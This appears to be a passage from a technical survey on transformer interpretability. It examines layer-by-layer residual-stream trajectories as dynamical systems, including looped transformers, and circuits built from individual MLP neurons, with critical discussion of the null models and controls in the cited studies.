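The previous section described how beliefs change from token to token. A transformer's state also changes from layer to layer at a single token, and several groups have used neuroscience tools to study that path. They measure its speed and curvature, look for rotations and attractors, and sometimes perturb the state to see whether it returns. The results are hard to interpret, partly because some of these measures give striking values even for paths that follow no rule.

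### A layer as a step in time

If $f_\ell$ is everything that layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

A computer can solve a differential equation $dh/dt = F(h,t)$ in much the same way. It works out the rate of change at the current state and moves a small distance in that direction:

$$h(t+\delta) = h(t) + \delta\,F(h(t),t)$$

This is Euler's method. With $\delta = 1$ and $f_\ell$ as the rate of change, the two formulas match, so we can treat depth as time and each layer as one time step.

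The match doesn't guarantee that a transformer behaves like a smooth flow. Euler's method is accurate only for small steps. Solutions of $dh/dt = -h$ decay smoothly to zero, but an Euler step of 2.5 turns $h$ into $-1.5h$, so the state changes sign and grows in magnitude.

The term "attractor" applies only loosely to an ordinary transformer, because each layer has its own weights. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines an attractor as a set that nearby states approach as the same rule repeats forever. Llama 3.1 8B has only 32 layers, and layer 11 may change a state that layer 10 leaves unchanged. Even if all the layers were identical, 32 steps might be too few for a state to get close to an attractor. A displacement that shrinks by 5% per step would still have 19% of its original size after the last layer.

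Attention causes another problem, because a layer's update also depends on the vectors at earlier tokens. Two tokens can have the same vector at layer 10 and different ones at layer 11 because their contexts differ. The state that determines the next update therefore includes the vectors at all the tokens so far. For a 50-token prompt in GPT-2 medium, that is 51,200 numbers instead of the 1,024 in a single token's vector.

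Finally, adding small updates makes a path look smooth whatever the updates are. Suppose each layer adds a random vector of the same length. In a space with thousands of dimensions, these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so after $\ell$ additions

$$\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell+1}) \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ell}{\ell+1}}$$

This is 0.82 after two additions and 0.98 after thirty. Neighbouring states look more and more alike, even though the layers have computed nothing.

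### Rotations and returns in Llama

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the residual stream before the attention part and before the MLP part of every layer, which gave 64 states per token. Each state has 4,096 numbers, which they call units.

Most units had similar values from one state to the next, with correlations that started above 0.8 and rose with depth. The researchers didn't expect this, because no operation in the residual stream singles out these units, but random additions would produce the same pattern. The distance moved per step also grew, most steeply in the last third of the model, which random additions of equal size wouldn't explain.

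To measure rotation, they plotted each unit's value against its slope (how fast the value changed with depth) and counted how many full turns the path's direction made. The average was 10.74 turns, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers.

However, a path in a plot of value against slope turns whenever the value goes up and down. It moves right while the slope is positive and left while the slope is negative, so it tends to go round clockwise. A random walk does this too. If the slope is the average of the steps before and after each point, the direction of a random walk's path turns by an average of $1/(4\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.18, of a circle per step. Over 64 states that makes about 11 turns, almost exactly the number Fernando and Guitchounts found. Their shuffled control doesn't rule out a random walk, because shuffling the points breaks the link between value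 and slope there as well. As with the false rotations in neural data, a better null model is needed to test the rotation. They also didn't compare their results with an untrained network.

Using a single prompt, they also replaced the model's state at a chosen layer with points from a grid in the plane of the top two principal components, then followed the state for the next 12 recordings. States moved at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to head back towards the original path, while states moved at layers 0 and 31 often ended up far from it.

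This is better evidence than the rotations because it tests how the layers treat states that the model hadn't reached on its own. But each replacement also erased everything outside the plane, and the researchers acknowledge that the model might respond differently to subtler changes. If the vectors at earlier tokens were still intact, attention could have restored the lost information from them, and the state would then have returned without an attractor.

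### How many dimensions the paths need

Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token passages and followed the last token of each through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium. The paths formed a fairly tight bundle. To find out how many dimensions mattered, the researchers kept only the directions along which the passages varied most after every layer, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. With 256 of the 1,024 directions, the change was only about a tenth of the typical difference between unrelated passages.

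This test is more informative than counting the directions that hold most of the variance. In the sentiment network, words like "not" caused displacements that held little variance but changed the answer. The 256 directions rotate gradually with depth, so the result doesn't mean that the same three-quarters of the space is unused at every layer.

The team then predicted later states from earlier ones. They stretched each passage's coordinates to match how widely the passages spread at the later layer, and rotated them to match that layer's main directions. The errors looked like random noise whose variance grew by about 20% per layer. A linear classifier could barely distinguish the predicted states from the real ones.

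The network is deterministic, so this "noise" is the part of each path that the bundle's average behaviour doesn't predict. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that this part contains the meaning of a passage. If so, their model describes the bundle well but leaves out what makes different passages lead to different next words.

Their controls show that training shapes the bundle. In an untrained GPT-2, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the formula for the noise failed. When the researchers reset only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped advancing at layer 12 and spread out around that point. They didn't test a model with shuffled layers. In the trained model, random tokens followed a path close to that of real text, although a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. Much of the shared path therefore seems to have little to do with what the text means.

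### Convergence and zigzags

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, found signs that these paths converge, possibly towards attractors, in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They represented each of 150 short prompts by the average of its token vectors, scaled to length one. Some prompts were about animals, vehicles or emotions. For each of these categories, they subtracted the average distance between prompts within it from the average distance to prompts outside it. The difference was near zero in early layers and peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in middle-to-late layers, which they call "consistent with attractor-like dynamics".

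Paths also bent more for reasoning prompts. The average angle between one step and the next was 41 to 48 degrees, compared with 15 to 18 degrees for prompts that only varied the wording.

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) reports that paths zigzag instead of flowing smoothly towards attractors. The study covers more than 25,000 chains of reasoning about law, science, code and mathematics, written by Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The average cosine between successive steps was about −0.4, or a turn of about 114 degrees, in every domain and at both model sizes.

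The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anderson's path runs across generated tokens at the final layer, from one token's vector to the next. Anderson suggests that attention and the MLPs cause the zigzag by pulling in opposite directions, but those components alternate within the layers, and the path stays at the final layer.

Unrelated points would produce almost the same number. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the vectors of three successive tokens, all of the same length and at right angles to one another. The first step is $b-a$ and the second is $c-b$, so $b$ appears in both with opposite signs:

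$$\cos = \frac{(b-a)\cdot(c-b)}{|b-a|\,|c-b|} = \frac{-|b|^2}{\sqrt2\,|b|\times\sqrt2\,|b|} = -\frac12$$

If the points also drift slowly, and the variance of the drift steps is half that of the scatter between tokens, the value is −0.4. The constant could therefore arise just because neighbouring tokens have quite different vectors. Anderson used no untrained or shuffled control and made no intervention.

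The evidence for attractors is also weak. Layers could bring prompts about animals closer together by adding a shared component to each, without pulling a displaced state back as an attractor would. Pandey and colleagues ran several controls. Convergence disappeared when they assigned the categories at random, and the differences in bending nearly disappeared in untrained networks. Shuffling the layers removed the rise in convergence with depth, but shuffling would do that to any quantity that rises with depth. They made no interventions and describe their findings as observational. One caption refers to "mock data" for a curve about ambiguous words, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

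### Judging an answer by its motion

A path might show whether an answer is right, even if nobody knows what the path computes. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions with candidate answers and measured the speed, acceleration, curvature and length of the resulting paths. Speed separated right from wrong answers best, but no measure worked reliably on every benchmark.

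They then trained a small recurrent network on the displacements $h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$ from every token and layer of Llama 3.1 8B. After training on one set of science questions, it averaged 79.3% on eight other benchmarks, compared with 70.5% for a linear probe on the middle layer. A version that ignored the order of the displacements got 73.2%, so the order carries information. This comparison partly substitutes for a shuffled-layer control. The researchers didn't test an untrained language model.

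*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) reports a retest against a stronger probe, for which the researchers chose the best layer on validation data. They also used a stricter score that required the right answer to beat every alternative. With the same science questions for training, the motion reader averaged 63.2% on unseen reasoning benchmarks and the probe averaged 64.1%, although the motion reader scored higher with each of the other five training sets. Adding two compressed descriptions of where the state was raised the motion reader's average to 75.2%. Making the motion reader four times as wide didn't close that gap.

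They conclude that motion alone "under-determines the computation", as the analogy with differential equations predicts. The rule $F$ assigns a direction of movement to each state, so a list of movements without the states doesn't specify the rule. In the colour and motion task, for example, a record of the push alone wouldn't show whether the push would count as evidence.

The retest didn't include an untrained language model or shuffled layers, and neither team changed the models' activations. Their results therefore show that activations differ between right and wrong answers, but not that the models use those differences. An attribution graph like the one for the Dallas prompt explains more about a single answer, because it identifies the features behind the updates.

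### Following a small push to the last layer

In a second study, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured how each layer would respond to a small change in its input. The matrix

$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial h_{\ell+1}}{\partial h_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial f_\ell}{\partial h_\ell}$$

converts a small push before layer $\ell$ into its effect after that layer. Multiplying the matrices for all the layers gives the effect at the end of the network. This product does for a finite stack of layers what the selection vector does for a line attractor, and it doesn't require an attractor.

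In Llama 3.1 8B, the product had an effective rank of 6.7, so only about seven of the 4,096 independent directions in which one could push the initial state still have much influence at the end. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to 42 afterward, so training caused most of the narrowing.

Much of this narrowing depends on one-way influence between patterns of activity. The two matrices in the selection vector example have the same eigenvalues, but only the motion-context matrix has this influence. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed this influence from Llama's matrices but kept the eigenvalues, the effective rank rose from 7.1 to 45.4. The same operation barely changed the untrained OLMo.

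They also emphasise that about 98% of the eigenvalues are complex, which means the layers rotate pairs of directions. Chance would produce a similar percentage. An $n \times n$ matrix of independent random numbers has about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$ real eigenvalues, which is 51 for $n = 4{,}096$, so almost 99% are complex.

The narrowing is a more solid result than the earlier rotations because it has an untrained control and a precise meaning. But the researchers passed each token's vector through a layer with no other tokens to attend to, so the matrices leave out most of what attention does. The removal experiment also changed only the matrices, and nobody ran the altered model on text.

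### Layers that repeat

Fixed points and orbits have a strict meaning in *looped transformers*, which apply the same block of layers many times before they produce a token. If $x$ is the prompt and $\Phi$ is one pass through the block, the state follows the same rule on every loop:

$$h_{t+1} = \Phi(h_t, x)$$

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a prominent example, Huginn. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it has 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens and does better on reasoning benchmarks when it uses up to 50 loops. Geiping and colleagues found that the state settles faster in some contexts than in others, and that the outcome depends little on the starting state. On some tokens, the state instead circled in an *orbit*, and on others it kept drifting in roughly one direction, which they call a *slider*. *Looped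 Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) notes that such paths are especially common on tokens that need extended computation.

The state can change from layer to layer even when the whole block has reached a fixed point. In a block of three layers, it could go from $a$ to $b$ to $c$ and back to $a$ on every loop. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the states between layers on mathematics problems. For one prompt on which Geiping and colleagues had seen an orbit, these intermediate states also followed orbits, so the full path contained cycles within cycles. Across a larger set of problems, orbits and sliders didn't occur on the same token, but each often appeared on tokens where other layers had reached a fixed point.

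Even here, an apparent orbit may be temporary. Suppose that near a fixed point each loop rotates the state's displacement from that point by 30 degrees and shrinks it by 5%. The state completes a turn every 12 loops, and its displacement falls to 54% of the original after one turn and 8% after 50 loops. A plot of the first few turns would look like an orbit, although the state is spiralling in towards the fixed point. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* raises the question of whether the published orbits support the computation or are slowly decaying motion left over after the rest of the state has settled.

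The same paper cites work in which looped transformers with the same design, training objective and performance settled into different dynamics, and only some of the models' states kept moving. The task those models learned therefore doesn't require continued motion, though a model whose state does keep orbiting could still use that motion.

Design choices also partly determine the fixed points. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports that states approach fixed points as the number of loops grows, until more loops barely change them. The fixed points depend on which loop counts the training covers and how the prompt enters each loop.

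A loop that receives the prompt only at the start can store information only in its state. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) proves that, under a technical assumption, almost every such network has only isolated fixed points, and finitely many if its states are bounded. These networks could therefore have only an approximate line attractor, made of slow points like those in trained recurrent networks.

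The evidence that each loop is one step of unspoken reasoning is mixed, according to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of the field. Probing studies often find instead that the model approaches fixed points or repeats the stages of an ordinary transformer.

Once a looped model reaches a fixed point, one list of active features describes its state on every later loop, but on an orbit the list changes from loop to loop, and those changes may or may not matter to the answer. Researchers could test whether they matter by damping the orbit and checking whether the model's answers get worse. Researchers have already added damping to another looped model, FPRM, to stabilise its oscillations around solutions.

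## Language-model circuits built from single neurons

The counting curve, the weekday circle and the belief fractals all lie in the residual stream. Neurons, the units inside the MLPs, are more likely to line up with single concepts. Several studies from 2026 suggest that many of these neurons have clear individual roles, and that researchers can trace circuits through them without first training a dictionary.

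In Llama 3.1 8B and many other current models, MLP neuron $i$ has the activation

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $h$ is the residual stream vector after rescaling. The first factor is a gate, which is close to zero when $g_i\cdot h$ is strongly negative and open when it is positive. The second factor can have either sign. The neuron then adds $a_i w_i$ to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a fixed vector. Since it can push along $w_i$ on some inputs and in the opposite direction on others, it could have two unrelated jobs, one for each sign. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles.

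### Two hundred neurons for "is" and "are"

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, using a standard test of subject–verb agreement. The test uses pairs of sentence openings. For example, Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder templates put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

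To rank the neurons, they estimated how much each one contributed to the model's preference $m$ for the right verb over the wrong one:

$$\text{score} = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

Here $\Delta v$ is the change in the neuron's activation between the two sentences. They calculated the derivative in a simplified copy of the model that held the attention patterns, the rescaling and the openness of each gate fixed at their actual values. They also halved the derivative at the product $pq$ inside each neuron, because the usual rule gives each factor credit for the whole product, which adds up to $2pq$. This method, RelP, needs one backward pass through the model, while the older method they compared it with needed ten.

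They then kept only the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations. If $m(C)$ is the preference that remains, $m(M)$ the full model's preference and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every neuron is at its average, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough for a score close to 1, and setting only those neurons to their average values removed nearly all of the preference. Circuits built from autoencoder features for the MLPs had to be about the same size. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models.

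Earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders partly because the baseline was the coordinates of the MLP's output rather than neuron activations. These coordinates are taken after the $w_i$ vectors are summed, and they have no special status. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

The number 200 is small partly because the task is narrow. Most of what a model needs to predict a verb is the same in both sentences of a pair, so the average activations can supply it. The test also replaced only MLP neurons and left attention running. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of 80%, too many for a person to read.

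### Dallas again, without a dictionary

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues had studied the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features. In Llama, 257 neurons passed the threshold Arora and colleagues had set. They sorted 23 of these, chosen for their particularly meaningful descriptions, into six groups, for "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

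They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the "state" group, and the five changes fitted the groups' labels. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

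This is strong evidence that a few neurons can carry an intermediate step, and a different method found the same steps in a different model. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so their clear labels are little evidence about the other 234. They had also excluded 12 neurons that were active on every prompt. Some of the labels are only approximate. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron promotes words ending in "un".

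### How many neurons have one job

Neurons seemed much harder to interpret in 2023. In a small one-layer model, Anthropic's rater gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who started the OpenAI project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that neurons are easier to interpret with better tools and newer models. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

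Cammarata thinks much apparent polysemanticity arises as training extends what a neuron originally detected. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might conclude that it combined unrelated things.

The 90% figure depends on several choices. Counting poles separately lets a neuron with two unrelated jobs count as two clean poles. This is sensible for predicting what the neuron adds to the stream, but it gives a higher percentage than counting whole neurons would. The threshold for weak activations also matters. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata says that including such responses tends to add related topics. What counts as "one job" is even more flexible, because a judge looking for a connection can often find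 one. Autoencoders trained on random transformers also got plausible labels, so a plausible label proves little by itself.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion that relies less on labels. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in those MLPs to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and a judge model using those descriptions was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated a neuron from random text. This test is easy because random text rarely shares the neuron's topic. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The simulation covered only strong activations,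 which the researchers find matter most to the model. They also say that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

The sparsity figure leaves out the model's shared expert, an MLP that processes every token, which the test left intact. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule once the shared expert is included, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. Across 23 open models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number of them, to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

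These numbers suggest that a complete explanation of one prediction in terms of neurons would be enormous, even if every neuron had a perfect label. They are consistent with the 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, because a model's prediction for the next token depends on much more than whether a verb is singular.

Routers can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert mostly tokens about chemistry, nearly all of the expert's neurons will seem to be about chemistry. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a clustering algorithm in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router's sorting. inneratom-ai hasn't run this test on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where routing depends much less on the token. In a response titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters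 (2026) asks whether the findings also hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns a model has to learn within the prompt.

### Judging neurons by what they add

A neuron that responds to many kinds of text could still have the same effect each time. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that is active on text about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John". Its automatically generated description, which is based on when the neuron is active, doesn't mention John.

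To find out what a neuron adds, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a technique from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). Like the study of small pushes in the previous section, the J-lens uses matrices that convert a change in one layer into its effect on later layers. It averages these matrices over many token positions, and applying the average to $w_i$ gives the words that the neuron tends to promote. By this measure, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

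The measure makes a low figure more likely in two ways. First, it counts the "John" neuron as clean, although the neuron would have counted as polysemantic in most studies before 2026, which looked at what activates a neuron. Second, the J-lens picks up only concepts that the model is ready to put into words. Pranav Viswanath quotes the lens's developers as saying that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and reports that the rest also affects behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A second concept could be in the part that the lens misses. Separately, Anthropic has since reported that very noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average.

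Besides using the lens, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They also switched neurons off to see how the model recalls facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons that are each interpretable.

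Neurons' output vectors may be easier to use for steering than their activations are for detection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that steering with these vectors worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The labels alone could explain the classifiers' advantage, but neurons like the "John" neuron would also make poor detectors.

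### Why units might specialise

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. Suppose an MLP should pass on two quantities, $a$ and $b$, each only when it exceeds 1. If each quantity has its own neuron, that neuron can subtract 1 and set negative results to zero. A neuron that receives $a+b$ gets the same total from $a=2$ and $b=0$ as from $a=b=1$, so it can't distinguish the two cases, even though only the first has a quantity above 1.

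Energy limits can also lead a network to represent variables in separate neurons. In 2023, James Whittington and colleagues proved that this happens for statistically independent variables if activity can't be negative and the network minimises energy. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found a weaker condition, which depends mainly on whether the variables can take their extreme values together.

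They studied a linear code, $z = Ws + b$, from which another linear map must recover the variables $s$. Activity $z$ can't be negative, and the network minimises its average square plus a penalty on the weights. Suppose that two variables are uncorrelated, average zero and range from −1 to 1. Separate neurons need a bias of 1 each to stay non-negative:

$$z_1 = s_1 + 1, \qquad z_2 = s_2 + 1$$

The biases of the two separate neurons add $1^2+1^2=2$ to the average energy. A mixed neuron in a larger population has activity $s_1+s_2+b$, and the variables contribute the same energy as before because they are uncorrelated. If both variables can be −1 at once, $b$ must be 2, which adds 4 to the energy, so separate neurons use less. But if the two variables are never low together and $s_1+s_2$ never falls below −1.2, a bias of 1.2 is enough and adds only 1.44, so mixing uses less energy.

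In one simulation by Dorrell and colleagues, removing a single data point turned a specialised code into a mixed one. They also trained nonlinear networks to report which region of an image contained a lit pixel and where in that region it was. When activity had to be non-negative and energy use was penalised, separate neurons represented the two answers. Neurons became mixed when the training data lacked extreme combinations of the answers, but not when it lacked combinations along the diagonal. Without these constraints, the network didn't separate the answers even when they were independent.

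The energy argument is weaker for language models, because most concepts are absent from most text. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when their concepts are present and 0 otherwise, so that neither needs a bias. One neuron that responds equally to both has an average energy of

$$E[(a+b)^2] = E[a^2]+E[b^2]+2E[ab]$$

and the last term is the extra cost of sharing. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, sharing raises the energy from 0.02 to 0.0202, an increase of only 1%. If the concepts never occur together, it costs nothing extra. Superposition also works best when concepts rarely occur together, so saving energy is unlikely to be the main reason for clean neurons in language models. The gated neurons in these models can also be negative, which the theory doesn't allow.

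Interference may matter more. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition throughout a network would cause too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably isn't worth the effort. She adds that a method for splitting a model's weights into parts found that the MLPs had fewer active parts than neurons. If so, the MLPs have little need to share neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that design changes have also helped, since gates may let an MLP hold more features without losing sparsity, and mixture-of-experts models use only some of their neurons on each token.

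### Why association cortex still looks mixed

Firing rates can't be negative and spikes use energy, but whether the same theory predicts specialised neurons in the prefrontal cortex depends on which combinations of variables an animal encounters. An animal that finds food in only one corner of a room never experiences most combinations of place and reward. Dorrell and colleagues use this idea to explain why grid cells in the entorhinal cortex shift their firing patterns around rewards in some experiments but not in others. Laboratory tasks leave out combinations too. In the 2013 memory task, for example, the monkeys never saw the same object twice in one sequence. That could favour mixed selectivity, but estimating how much would require working out the theory's predictions for that task.

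The prefrontal cortex may also need to represent combinations of the original variables. The theory assumes that a linear readout has to recover each variable, and separate neurons do that well. But an animal that has to solve an exclusive-or task with colour and shape needs the combination of the two. A neuron that specialises in this combination represents a single concept if the combination counts as one, but an experimenter who tests for colour and shape will classify the neuron as mixed. Wójcik and colleagues found that such neurons became more common as monkeys learned which pairs predicted a reward.

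Transformers are also less noisy than brains. Their activations are almost exactly reproducible, so they have less need for the protection that mixed codes offer against unreliable neurons.

Some of the contrast also comes from differences in method. A neuroscientist records a cell during one or two tasks and fits its whole response to a few chosen variables. An interpretability researcher can search billions of words for the texts that activate a neuron most strongly, ignore weak responses, and judge positive and negative activations separately. If a neuroscientist tested the "John" neuron with two variables, "computer security" and "religion", it would appear to have mixed selectivity. Some prefrontal neurons might have equally simple roles that nobody has thought to test. Without comparable measurements, it is hard to know how much simpler the roles of language-model neurons are.

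### Clean neurons in a crowded stream

The residual stream is still hard to read. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 MLP neurons add their outputs to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or about 112 neurons per dimension. At most 4,096 output vectors can be at right angles to one another, so most must overlap with others even if every neuron has only one function. Linsefors therefore expects something like superposition in the stream but not in the MLP neurons. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, also expects to need different tools for different parts of a model. He considers MLPs fairly tractable already but wants one method that finds subspaces in the residual stream and another that decomposes attention weights.

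A neuron that responds cleanly to one feature can also be one of several neurons that together cover a curve. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron whose contribution was higher for a sum ending in that digit than for a sum ending in a different digit in more than 90% of comparisons. They also found a neuron for odd and even sums and one for divisibility by 5, but none for remainders after division by 3 or 7. This fits the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that Feucht and colleagues found in the same family of models. All the last-digit neurons are in layer 19 or later, just after the layer 18 MLP where Feucht and colleagues located the addition.

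A simple model shows how the two findings could fit together. On a circle with a period of 10, neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. A neuron that measures how closely the state points towards 7 gets 1 for a sum ending in 7 and 0.81 for one ending in 6 or 8. If it then subtracts 0.85 and sets negative results to zero, it is active only for sums ending in 7. Ten such neurons would have ten correct labels, but the circle that made the addition possible would not appear in any of them. It would be even harder to find from the automatic descriptions. For example, the description of one of the real neurons for 7 includes years ending in 7 and US presidents.

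A neuron's label may also leave out the rule that determines its effect. In a sentiment network, for example, one unit could perfectly represent a word's score and another a recent "not", but their labels wouldn't show how the "not" changes the next word's effect. Neuron circuits can include some of these interactions because the weights between neurons are part of the model and don't have to be approximated by a dictionary. But RelP, like attribution graphs, freezes the attention patterns, so researchers who used it on the line-breaking task might find the neurons that detect the end of a line, but not how the boundary heads compare the character count with the line's width.
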